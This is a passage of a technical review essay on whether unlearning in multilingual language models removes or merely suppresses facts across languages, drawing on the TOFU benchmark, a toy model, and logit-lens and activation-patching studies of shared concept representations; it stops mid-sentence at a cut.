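# Language-neutral concept representations and where forgetting must act in multilingual models

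## What does it mean for a multilingual model to forget, and why might the layer matter?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain material. Demand for it comes from European data protection law, which gives people a right to demand the erasure of their personal data, from publishers who object to models that reproduce their texts, and from developers who want to remove hazardous knowledge from existing models. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, describe the research as heavily centred on English. Yet many models work in dozens of languages, and a person who gets no answer in English can ask again in German. Whether the German question retrieves the fact depends on how the model stores it and which part of the model the unlearning changed.

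A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes in information from other tokens, and then a small network called an MLP transforms each vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, and the model uses the last hidden state to score every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does. The model computes new hidden states for every question, so what it has learned lasts only in its weights, which stay the same until someone trains it again.

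Early layers are nearest the input, late layers are nearest the output, and middle layers lie between, with boundaries that differ by model. On a common account, which Xiang and colleagues take as background, the early layers process the surface form of a particular language, the middle layers work in a concept space that several languages share, and the late layers turn the result back into one language. A hidden state in that shared space is called language-neutral because it encodes a given meaning in much the same way whatever language the question is in. If so, a change to the middle layers could affect every language at once, while a change near the output might affect only one.

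### Removal and suppression

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the strict definition of unlearning. The full training set D is divided into the forget set F, which is the material to be forgotten, and the retain set R, which is the rest. Because training involves chance, the same data can yield many slightly different models. Exact unlearning therefore requires the changed model to follow the same probability distribution as retain-only models, which are trained from scratch on R alone. This is rarely possible for large models, so researchers accept a model whose distance from the retain-only standard stays under some tolerance.

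A model's distance from the retain-only model can be measured in weights or in behaviour, and in practice behaviour means answers to a finite list of prompts. A model can match the retain-only model on the whole list and still hold the fact. This report therefore distinguishes removal, where the model no longer holds the information in a usable form, from suppression, where the information remains but the model no longer expresses it on the tested questions.

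The literature uses "removal" and "suppression" inconsistently. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classify methods by intention and put gradient ascent, the oldest of the common techniques, under removal. Yoon and colleagues put it under suppression because it lowers the probability of certain outputs. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Ren and colleagues also review findings that many methods intended for removal end up suppressing instead. A method's intention doesn't determine its result, so the two words are better used to describe outcomes.

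Even a model retrained without certain data may produce outputs resembling them, because models generalise, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They also note that a model, unlike a database, has no entry to delete. Conversely, a model's failure to produce information is weak evidence that the information has been removed. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) covers 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and finds that most of them leave the supposedly forgotten features in the intermediate layers, where an intervention can bring them back into use. The same concern applies to language models.

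### What the training objective asks for

Most unlearning methods continue training with a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small, in two parts:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights and λ sets how much the retain set counts. The retain term either rewards correct answers on the retain set or penalises drift from the original model's predictions there. The forgetting term is where methods differ most. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training:

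$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The symbol π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer y given question x, and the expectation is an average over the forget set. Making this quantity small makes the correct answers unlikely. Unfortunately the logarithm has no floor. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that the push stays about as strong after an answer has all but vanished, so the weights keep moving away from where they started, and the model ends up producing gibberish. Their remedy, known as NPO, treats each forget-set answer as a rejected response:

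$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The reference π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning, and β is a positive constant. NPO's gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer's probability falls. With β = 1, the factor is about 0.18 once the answer has dropped to a tenth of its original probability. In a simplified logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights drift in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

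NPO adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, to use only the rejected one. Xiang and colleagues mostly use DPO itself, with the true answer as the rejected response and one of 100 phrasings of "I don't know", translated into each language, as the preferred response.

All these forgetting terms depend only on the probabilities of final answers. How the network brings those probabilities about is left open. Training may alter any layer, and whatever lowers the right probability at little cost to the retain set will do. (RMU, which pushes hidden states for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector, is an exception, because its user picks a layer.)

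### TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors

Nobody knows exactly which documents a model learned a real fact from. To avoid this problem, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, use invented facts. They had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, starting from attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. For example, one pair is about the genre of Carmen Montenegro, who writes historical fiction. They first fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on all 200 authors. They then try to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them, which gives the 1%, 5% and 10% splits. A model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors serves as the retain-only model.

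Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, raised the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98. Before fine-tuning, the model had never encountered these authors, so forgetting them should return the overlap to about 0.36, not to zero. A model that refuses every question would fall below that level.

Maini and colleagues therefore use a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one. A statistical test compares these ratios between the unlearned and the retain-only model, and a p-value above 0.05 means that the test detects no difference between them. None of their four baseline methods passed this test on the 1% split, and on larger splits the models that forgot well became unusable. Zhang and colleagues later passed it on the 10% split by combining NPO with a retain term,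 while keeping most of the model's other abilities intact. But as Yoon and colleagues complain, several later papers use TOFU without the retain-only model and only count failures to answer, so suppressing knowledge can count as forgetting it.

Xiang and colleagues translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish so they could separately choose the languages used to teach a model facts, make it unlearn them and question it about them. They caution that facts learned in fine-tuning may behave differently from facts learned in the original training.

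Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, supply useful vocabulary for such experiments. Source languages are those used for unlearning, and held-out languages appear only in testing. A route is a combination of question language and answer language. They measure what remains on a route as

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{retain-only}}}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}} - p_{\text{retain-only}}}$$

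where each p is the average probability of the correct answers. A value of 0 matches the retain-only model, and 1 means that unlearning achieved nothing on that route.

### A toy model with two languages and two facts

The following model is a deliberate simplification, with no attention and a single step for each stage:

$$\text{answer} = D_a\,W\,E_q\,x$$

The vector x encodes a question. E_q converts a question in language q into a language-neutral vector, W is a fact store that all languages share, and D_a converts the result into words in language a. Some theory supports treating a matrix as a fact store. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that a d × d matrix can hold d² associations, up to logarithmic factors. They build the matrix as a sum with one term per fact, and each term links a subject's vector to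 its answer's vector.

Take English and German, and two TOFU facts: Montenegro writes historical fiction (to be forgotten) and Evelyn Desmet writes dystopian fiction (to be kept). In English the question about Montenegro is (1, 0) and the one about Desmet is (0, 1). In German the codes are the other way round, to mimic different wording. Let

$$E_{\text{en}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad E_{\text{de}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad D_{\text{en}}=D_{\text{de}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

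E maps both versions of the Montenegro question to (1, 0). The store turns that into (3, 0), a score of 3 for historical fiction and 0 for dystopian fiction. D then attaches these scores to English or German words, and the highest-scoring one is the answer.

The first edit damages the early stage by replacing the top-left 1 in E_en with 0. The English question about Montenegro then becomes (0, 0) and produces no answer in either language. The German question still yields 3, even when the answer has to be in English. Questions about Desmet are unaffected. In a larger version with more facts per author, this edit would make everything about Montenegro unreachable from English, because it acts on the author rather than on individual facts about her.

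Making the same replacement in D_en reverses the pattern. The model no longer answers "historical fiction" in English, whatever the language of the question, but it still answers English questions correctly in German. The edit would also stop the model from giving this genre in English for any other historical novelist. A retain set containing one such novelist would penalise the edit and so push training towards a change that depends on the author.

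Replacing the 3 in W with 0 makes Montenegro's genre disappear on all four routes. This is the only one of the three edits that removes the association. The other two leave it in W, cut off from some questions or some answers.

The fourth case leaves all the matrices unchanged and adds a third slot after W, for declining to answer. This slot holds 5 whenever the language-neutral vector for Montenegro appears. The state becomes (3, 0, 5), and D turns the 5 into "I don't know" or its German equivalent. None of the four routes produces the answer, just as if the fact were gone. But the 3 remains in the state, and subtracting the 5 restores the answer in both languages. Xiang and colleagues interpret unlearning in their models similarly, as a suppression signal that is largely independent of language.

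TOFU's truth ratio would detect this particular signal. If the model converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating them, as is usual, the wrong genre is about 0.05 times as likely as the right one, with or without the 5. After real damage to W, the two are equally likely and the ratio is 1. But a signal that subtracted 3 from the first slot would also give a ratio of 1 with W intact, so a ratio of 1 doesn't prove removal.

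Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, measured something close to the fourth case. Their small networks compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct the features. Further training pushes one output towards zero. In 100 networks with a frozen encoder (the compressing stage), the silenced output no longer indicated whether its feature was present, scoring 0.505 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Restoring one number, the output's old bias, raised the score to 0.815. Recovery was partial, with 35.5% of cases detected at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Freezing the encoder guaranteed that the information was preserved.

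When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder learn as fast as the decoder, restoring the bias had no effect (0.501), although flexible predictors could still find traces of the feature inside the model. The feature disappeared from the output whether or not the encoder learned this fast, but the two setups differed in the layers that training could change.

The same experiments show that the toy model understates the damage deletion can cause. Its two facts occupy separate slots, whereas facts in a real store overlap. In networks where two features shared one axis, deleting the direction of the first more than doubled the error on the second. Facts also overlap in Nichani and colleagues' store, which holds far more facts than it has independent directions. Cutting a fact out of W can therefore damage others, and suppression may be the easier way to satisfy the retain term.

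### What if each language has its own store?

Suppose that instead of sharing a single W, English questions go through W_en and German ones through W_de, each with its own copy of both facts. Damage to E or D has the same effects as before. But damage to W_en blocks answers only to English questions, and so does a decline signal attached to W_en, so forgetting in German would need a second edit.

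This alternative is plausible. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the standard type of language model, on invented facts in two synthetic languages. All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language of learning, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%, and facts carried over only where the model had formed unified representations. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an English model trained further on Persian text. Very little knowledge carried over when every mention of the facts' subjects was removed from the Persian data and the answer choices included wrong answers that were hard to rule out. Poor transfer does not prove that the stores are separate, since a shared store with a weak Persian E or D would produce similar results.

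Damage to W produces the same answers as a decline signal, and damage to E_en produces the same answers as damage to a separate English store. Telling the cases in each pair apart requires intervening on hidden states, for example by copying a state from the German question into the model's run on the English one. The table gives the predictions for the Montenegro fact, where EN→DE means an English question and a German answer.

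| Case | EN→EN | EN→DE | DE→EN | DE→DE | Prediction for hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early damage (E for English) | lost | lost | kept | kept | Copying the German state from just before the store restores the English question |
| Late damage (D for English) | lost | kept | lost | kept | States after the store still carry the genre for both question languages |
| Damage to the shared store (W) | lost | lost | lost | lost | No state carries the genre, and cancelling a signal restores nothing |
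| Shared decline signal after W | declined | declined | declined | declined | Subtracting one signal restores all four routes |
| Separate stores, English one damaged | lost | lost | kept | kept | Copying the German state from before the store fails; copying it from after the store works |

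## Do multilingual models represent meaning separately from language?

The toy model assumes that E turns the English and German questions into the same vector. Nobody expects a real model to be that exact, but researchers have tested whether its hidden states contain a part that represents only meaning, and whether later layers use that part regardless of the question's language. One method decodes hidden states from the middle layers into predictions, as if they came from the last layer. The other copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. The decoding method came first, and it surprised researchers because a model translating from French to Chinese seemed to pass through English.

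### Reading hidden states with the logit lens

A model makes its prediction by multiplying the last hidden state by an unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and then turning the resulting scores into probabilities. Hidden states have the same length after every layer, so the same operation works on any of them. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does just this:

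$$p_\ell(t) = \frac{\exp(u_t\cdot h_\ell)}{\sum_{s}\exp(u_s\cdot h_\ell)}$$

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, rescaled in the same way as the final hidden state would be, and u_t is the row of U for token t. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The most probable token is the one the model would produce if it skipped all the remaining layers.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to three sizes of Llama 2. English made up about 90% of the model's training text and Chinese 0.13%. Each prompt had one obvious next word. One task was translation, in which the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth, such as "fleur", without one. In the other two tasks, it had to repeat a word or fill in one missing from a sentence. For Chinese, they picked 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese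 and English, so they could read off the probabilities of both versions of a word, such as 花 and "flower", at every layer.

The largest version, Llama 2 70B, has 80 layers. In the first 40, neither "flower" nor 花 has noticeable probability, and the lens spreads probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. From layer 41 to layer 70, "flower" dominates, although the prompt contains no English. 花 overtakes it only in the last ten layers. The smaller versions show the same pattern, as do prompts in German, French and Russian. The exception was the task of repeating a Chinese word, where the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English. Wendler and colleagues suspect that their choice of single-token words contributed to the rise in Chinese.

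Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers as working with concepts, and they resist the conclusion that the model translates into English, processes the text in English and translates back. On their reading, the vectors for these concepts lie nearer to English words than to words in other languages because the model was trained on so much English. They also measured how far hidden states point in the directions that U uses to score tokens. On a scale where a typical token's own vector counts as 100%, the states stay at around 20% until layer 70 and then climb to 30%. The lens therefore does not detect most of a middle-layer state, and this part may hold information about the context or the target language.

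A state can favor an English word without containing anything about English. In a simple example, each vector has two coordinates, one for the concept and one for the language. The vector for "flower" is (1, −0.5) and the vector for 花 is (0.8, 0.5). A middle-layer state of (5, 0) has no language component, but it gives "flower" a score of 5 and 花 a score of 4, which makes the English word about 2.7 times as likely. If the late layers then add 2 to the language coordinate, the scores become 4 and 5, which makes the Chinese word more likely. The English phase in this example occurs only because "flower" has a larger concept coordinate than 花.

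Wendler and colleagues' account has the same three stages as the toy model, and adds that the early layers assemble tokens into words and larger units. They acknowledge that this account is an interpretation of what the lens shows in one family of models on very simple tasks.

### Shared states without a pivot language

If the English phase is a side effect of English-heavy training, a model trained on a different mix of languages should have a different phase or none. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* with two English-dominant models (Llama 2 and Llama 3), the Chinese-dominant Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, whose training text was more evenly balanced.

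They first compared the hidden states of 5,260 English sentences with those of their professional Chinese translations, without using the lens. They measured cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. Because any two sentences have somewhat similar states, they subtracted the average similarity of sentences that don't match. Translations still had more similar states than non-matching sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers, and this was also true in BLOOM.

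The lens results differed by type of model. Llama 3 went through an English phase when it processed Chinese text. From about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32, its states were closer to the English version of the next word than to the Chinese one. In Baichuan-2, English text instead passed through a Chinese phase. BLOOM had no clear phase of either kind, and the tokens nearest its states were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. So BLOOM has similar middle states for translations but no pivot language that the lens can detect. The shared space and the English phase are separate phenomena, and finding one isn't evidence for the other.

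Similarity is also limited evidence, because two states can resemble each other in a part that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues therefore tested whether changing a hidden state affects the output. They subtracted the hidden state for the English trigger word "Bad" from the one for "Good" and added the difference at an intermediate layer while Llama 3 was continuing a Spanish or Chinese text. The sentiment of the continuations changed about as much as it did with Spanish or Chinese trigger words, so later layers do use something that English shares with these languages. But sentiment is a broad property of a text, and an unlearning method has to find something much narrower, such as one author or one fact.

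### Activation patching

Activation patching tests narrower claims. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves the hidden state at a chosen token and layer. They then run the model on a target prompt, replace the hidden state at the corresponding token and same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the answer changes, the later layers must be using something that differed between the two states. Repeating this for every layer shows where each kind of information starts to affect the answer.

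Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, patched Llama 2 7B as it translated single words. In their running example the source prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the state of the last token in the prompt, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs of prompts:

- After a patch at layers 0 to 11 the model still produced "lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had happened.
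- At layers 12 to 16 it produced "limone", which is "lemon" in Italian.
- From about layer 16 onwards it produced "libro", "book" in Italian.

By layer 12, the last token's state determines the output language but not yet the concept, so patching it there changes only the language.

This result fits two hypotheses. The first is that concept and language are separate parts of the state, so the late layers need only one procedure per output language to put the concept into words. The second is that they are entangled, so the state represents something like "the German word Buch" and the model has a translation procedure for each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues next changed the concept without changing the output language. They patched the state of the word to be translated, rather than that of the last token, at a given layer and all later ones, and the model produced "book" in Chinese.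 The entangled hypothesis can also explain this result, because the model may have a procedure for translating German into Chinese.

Averaging separates the two. If each state is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part, the average over k languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\text{language } i}$$

If a multilingual model represents concepts separately from language, averaging its representations of a word across languages should preserve the concept and blur only the language parts. If concept and language are entangled, the average of the German word "Buch" and its counterparts in Spanish, Russian and so on is a mixture that corresponds to no word, and the model should translate it badly.

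Dumas and colleagues averaged states from five source prompts and patched the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. Each source prompt had a different input language (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian) and a different output language. The correct Chinese word became more probable than with a single source prompt. Averaging several prompts that shared one language pair did not produce this gain, so it came from mixing languages. They saw the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, whose developers trained it specifically to be multilingual. The models could also write a dictionary definition from an averaged state.

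This is strong evidence against full entanglement, at least for the simple, picturable nouns in the test. Dumas and colleagues didn't test words that lack a counterpart in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", and they leave open the possibility of subtler kinds of entanglement. Layer 16 is roughly where the last token receives the concept from the word's position, but the model may have formed the concept well before that, at a different token. An unlearning method that acts on the question's last token could therefore act too late to affect how the concept forms.

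### When the shared space appears in training

All these models had finished training. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tracked a model during training, using 26 saved versions of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. They repeated the averaging experiment with 398 nouns and dozens of pairs of source languages (42 for a French-to-English prompt), none of which included English or the languages of the target prompt. They also required the whole word to match, whereas Dumas and colleagues checked only the first token of the answer, which can't distinguish "organ" from "organizer".

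The saved versions give little support to the idea that a model learns concepts language by language and merges them later. From early in training, patching in an averaged concept worked at least as well for most language pairs as letting the model translate the word normally. For comparison, Körner and colleagues also took states from prompts in which the model only copied an English word, but these did not become usable much sooner than the averaged ones.

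The gain from patching depended mostly on the output language. It was largest for English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data. The input language mattered much less, as expected if patching bypasses the stage that converts the input, although results fluctuated for Swahili, which the model had seen little or none of in training. A concept can thus be present in the middle layers even when the model has trouble expressing it in a particular language. Someone testing in Russian whether a model has unlearned a fact could mistake that trouble for forgetting.

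Körner and colleagues had native speakers label the outputs and found that some of the gains from averaging were changes in behaviour rather than better translation. This qualifies Dumas and colleagues' comparison of averaging to a majority vote that filters out noise. For example, the French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without patching, the model chose "avocado", which the word list counted as wrong; with the averaged state, it chose "attorney". Other languages have different words for the two, so the average carries only one of the meanings. Similarly, patching changed the translation of the Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow". Where the model had copied the French "tour" into English, patching made it write "tower".

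A higher score after averaging therefore doesn't mean that the averaged state is a purer version of the concept. But the basic result still holds, because the model turned the average into a word in a language that had contributed nothing to it. When it failed, the model more often produced a near miss, such as "dress" for "skirt", than an unrelated word. Patching worked poorly for the rarest nouns, and with French and Spanish input it did more harm than good. Unlearning often concerns obscure people rather than everyday objects, so the result may not carry over to it.

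### Opposites in three languages

Patching moves everything in a hidden state at once. In 2025 Anthropic published a finer analysis of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The analysis breaks the model's internal activity into features, learned patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and estimates how they influence each other. The researchers gave the model the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, to be completed with the opposite of "small".

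In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the text, using cues such as the opening quotation mark, and steered the model to the word for "large" in that language. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt it was completing. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

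These experiments come closest to the separation that the toy model assumes, but even here the sharing is only partial. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, and only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams. The synonym swap also worked only when the features' activity was raised to about four times its normal level, so these features probably carry only part of the computation.

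The researchers then measured what share of active features two languages have in common on translated paragraphs. The overlap was low at both ends of the network and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which don't share a script. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which uses the same kind of feature analysis, finds a shared middle region whether or not English dominates the training data. It attributes failures in languages other than English partly to weak features in the late layers, much as Körner and colleagues' results suggest.

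### Is the shared space neutral, or is it English?

Languages can share a representation space that still favours one of them. If a model's middle layers are language-neutral, unlearning done in Turkish should transfer to English about as easily as unlearning done in English transfers to Turkish. If those layers favour English, unlearning should transfer better when it is done in English.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that multilingual models' internal representations lean toward English. They had four large models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in intermediate layers before the model output the word. For Mandarin, the share of words for which it did ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four models, to 71% in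 Gemma-2-27B, the least multilingual. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but words like "the" and "and" mostly did not, at least in Aya and Llama 3.1 70B.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics, such as animals, by adding a vector to the hidden states. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than those computed from sentences in the output language. They reason that if the models used a universal space, the language of the source sentences should not matter.

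This doesn't contradict Dumas and colleagues, because the two groups tested different things. Averaging rules out a separate, entangled concept for each language, but it can't distinguish a neutral shared vector from one that leans towards English, because averaging would preserve either one equally well. Schut and colleagues agree that much is shared. They blended the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch and found that the models still answered about as accurately as expected from their accuracy in the two languages. The size and nature of the lean towards English remain in dispute.

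The evidence from the lens is weaker than it looks, for the reason in the two-coordinate example above: a state with no language component can still decode as English. Steering is better evidence because it measures what the model writes. Even so, English vectors may work better simply because the model extracts topics more cleanly from a language it knows well. Wu and colleagues found English only about as good as the text's own language for steering sentiment. And in Körner and colleagues' experiments, states from English copying prompts were the best source early in training when the output was English, but no better than the averages without English, and sometimes worse, when the output was Chinese or Russian. (That comparison isn't quite fair, since it sets one pair of languages against an average of dozens.)

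Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, show how much the results depend on the probe. They examined the same hidden states with three probes, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first was the ordinary logit lens, and the second was the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer so that the state better predicts the final output. The third did not use the vocabulary. It modelled each language's states as a cluster and calculated which cluster a new state most resembled.

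English appeared most with the logit lens and much less with the cluster probe. In Llama 3.1, the cluster probe's results already favoured the task language at depths where the logit lens still showed a good deal of English. The tuned lens results also favoured the task language, but this is hardly independent evidence, because the tuned lens is trained to predict the final word. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it because it would erase any detour through English. English was strongly present alongside the task language in Llama 2, less so in Aya 23 and still less in Apertus, a highly multilingual model. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that none of the probes reveals a single internal language. A state in the French cluster could still contain a shared concept, since a vector can have a French part and a common part at once.

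The lean toward English may consist of a more direct path from shared features to English words. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for "large" directly make the English word more likely, while words in other languages depend more on intermediate features specific to those languages. Researchers at Anthropic describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output.

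### A causal test of the English default

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested for such a default by patching. They collected sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last token's state from the successful run into the failing one. If the translation improved, the state could have supplied the sentence's content or only a general push, for example towards a certain language. So they repeated each patch with a state from an unrelated sentence and with the average state over all successful runs, neither of which can supply the right content. They also tried adding only the average difference between successful and failing runs.

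In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patches from runs with English output began to switch the answer into English at layers 15 and 16. Patches from the unrelated sentence worked as well as those from the matching one. On a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct English translation, either patch scored about 8 points higher than the unpatched output at layer 15 and 28.5 points higher at layer 16. At these layers, the patches push the output towards English regardless of the sentence's meaning.

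Content followed one layer later. The test used multiple-choice reading questions with four options, and each patch came from the same question in a language in which the model had answered it correctly. Accuracy was 22% when patching at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while the controls stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. The choice of a specific non-English language took effect only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, at different depths.

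This goes some way towards settling the dispute, because it shows that a lean towards English can sit alongside the content instead of being built into it. It doesn't prove that the content itself is neutral. The experiments also disagree about when the target language enters:

| Study | Model | Meaning available | English phase or signal | Target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wendler and colleagues (lens) | Llama 2 70B, 80 layers | from 41 | 41–70 | 71–80 |
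| Wu and colleagues (lens) | Llama 3 8B, 32 layers | from about 17 | about 17–31 | after 31 |
| Dumas and colleagues (patching) | Llama 2 7B, 32 layers | from about 16 | not tested | from 12 |
| Qian and Scherrer (patching) | Gemma-3-4B, 34 layers | from 17 | 15–16 | from 24 |

In every row, across two methods and four models, the meaning becomes available at the last token about halfway through the network. The target language comes before the meaning in Dumas and colleagues' experiment and after it in the others. This is easy to explain for the two lens studies, because a state can carry the instruction to answer in Italian long before it resembles an Italian word, and the lens detects only the resemblance. The difference between the two patching studies is harder to explain. One used single words and the other whole sentences, and the languages differed too. Dumas and colleagues also mention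 parallel work on factual questions in which the concept came before the language, the reverse of what they found. Unlearning mostly concerns factual questions, so layer boundaries from translation experiments may not apply to it.

### Where sharing is uneven

Multilingual models share representations across languages to different degrees. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, studied grammar in fifteen languages and four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. For a sentence such as "The man near the cabinet is", they searched the hidden states for a single direction that controls whether the model continues with "is" or "are". When they changed the hidden state along the same direction in another language, the verb there tended to switch too, far more than in control tests, so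 the languages share some of the mechanism. The effect was stronger between languages with more similar syntax.

The study found signs that this similarity matters more in larger models for two of the three constructions it tested. Anthropic's comparison suggests the opposite, since the larger model shared more features between English and Chinese. The first study measured grammar and Anthropic's measured the content of paragraphs, in models of different sizes, and nobody has yet run both tests on the same models. Either way, German is a favourable case for testing whether unlearning in English carries over to another language.

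The language part of a hidden state is no easier to isolate than the meaning. Removing a few directions that encode the language would leave pure meaning only if those directions contained everything about the language. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that earlier work, including the patching experiments, doesn't show that they do, or that they control how the model uses the language. Qian and Scherrer reproduced the switch to English by adding one direction, but when they broke the hidden states down into features, no set of features had the same effect. A method that edits only features could therefore miss a signal that the model uses.

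Finally, the shared region depends on which languages the model was trained on. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, trained 40 small models of 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages, keeping everything else as equal as they could. Separately trained models use different coordinates, so the researchers first rotated one model's vectors to match the other's on 3,000 common English words. Then they compared where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red against white.

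The bilingual models placed the English concepts differently from the English-only models. In all 32 comparisons, this gap was larger than the gap between English-only models that differed only in their random starting point. It was close to zero for the vectors that enter the network, peaked on average in the middle layers and shrank again towards the output. The gap remained when both models were trained on the same amount of English, so it wasn't explained by the bilingual models having less English training data.

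This counts against a language-neutral middle if "neutral" means that a concept has the same place whatever languages the model knows. But it is also what one would expect if the languages share that region, because adding Bulgarian should have left English alone if English were represented separately. Mukherjee and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism, and competition between languages for a small model's limited capacity could have a similar effect. They trained each bilingual model only once and compared only hidden states, so it is still unknown whether these shifts change anything the models write.

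## Does a shared concept mean that a fact is stored only once?

The patching experiments suggest that "cat" and the French "chat" lead to much the same concept in a model's middle layers. The model could still store its facts about cats separately for each language. A fact such as "X was born in Y" is a link between concepts. The concepts appear in hidden states, but the link lies in the weights, so two languages could share both concepts while using separate links.

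Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for the author Carmen Montenegro and one for the language, so that an English question about her gives (3, 1) and a German one gives (3, −1). These states have a high cosine similarity of 0.8. Suppose also that one unit in an MLP adds the two coordinates, subtracts 3 and turns any negative result into 0. It outputs 1 for the English question and 0 for the German one. If this unit is what adds "historical fiction" to the state, the model can retrieve her genre only in English and needs a second unit to retrieve it in German. A unit that ignored the language coordinate and subtracted 2 from the first would output 1 for both questions. The similarity of the two states is 0.8 in either case, so we can't use it to determine how many copies of the fact the model stores.

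### The steps of recall

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. The prompt contains the first two, and the model must supply the third. Earlier work on English-only models described this in three steps. The model first builds up information about the subject at the subject's last token. Attention then carries information about the relation and the subject to the last token of the prompt, where later layers extract the object.

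Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, looked for these steps in XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, three multilingual models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. To locate the first step, they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which damaged the answer, and then restored the original values in one part of the network at a time. In EuroLLM and mT5, restoring the early MLPs at the subject's last token did much to recover the answer, at similar depths across languages. XGLM had no such early site. Similar depth is weak evidence for a shared store, because the English and German versions of a fact could occupy different units in the same layer.

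They learned more by patching the last token's state from an English prompt into another prompt:

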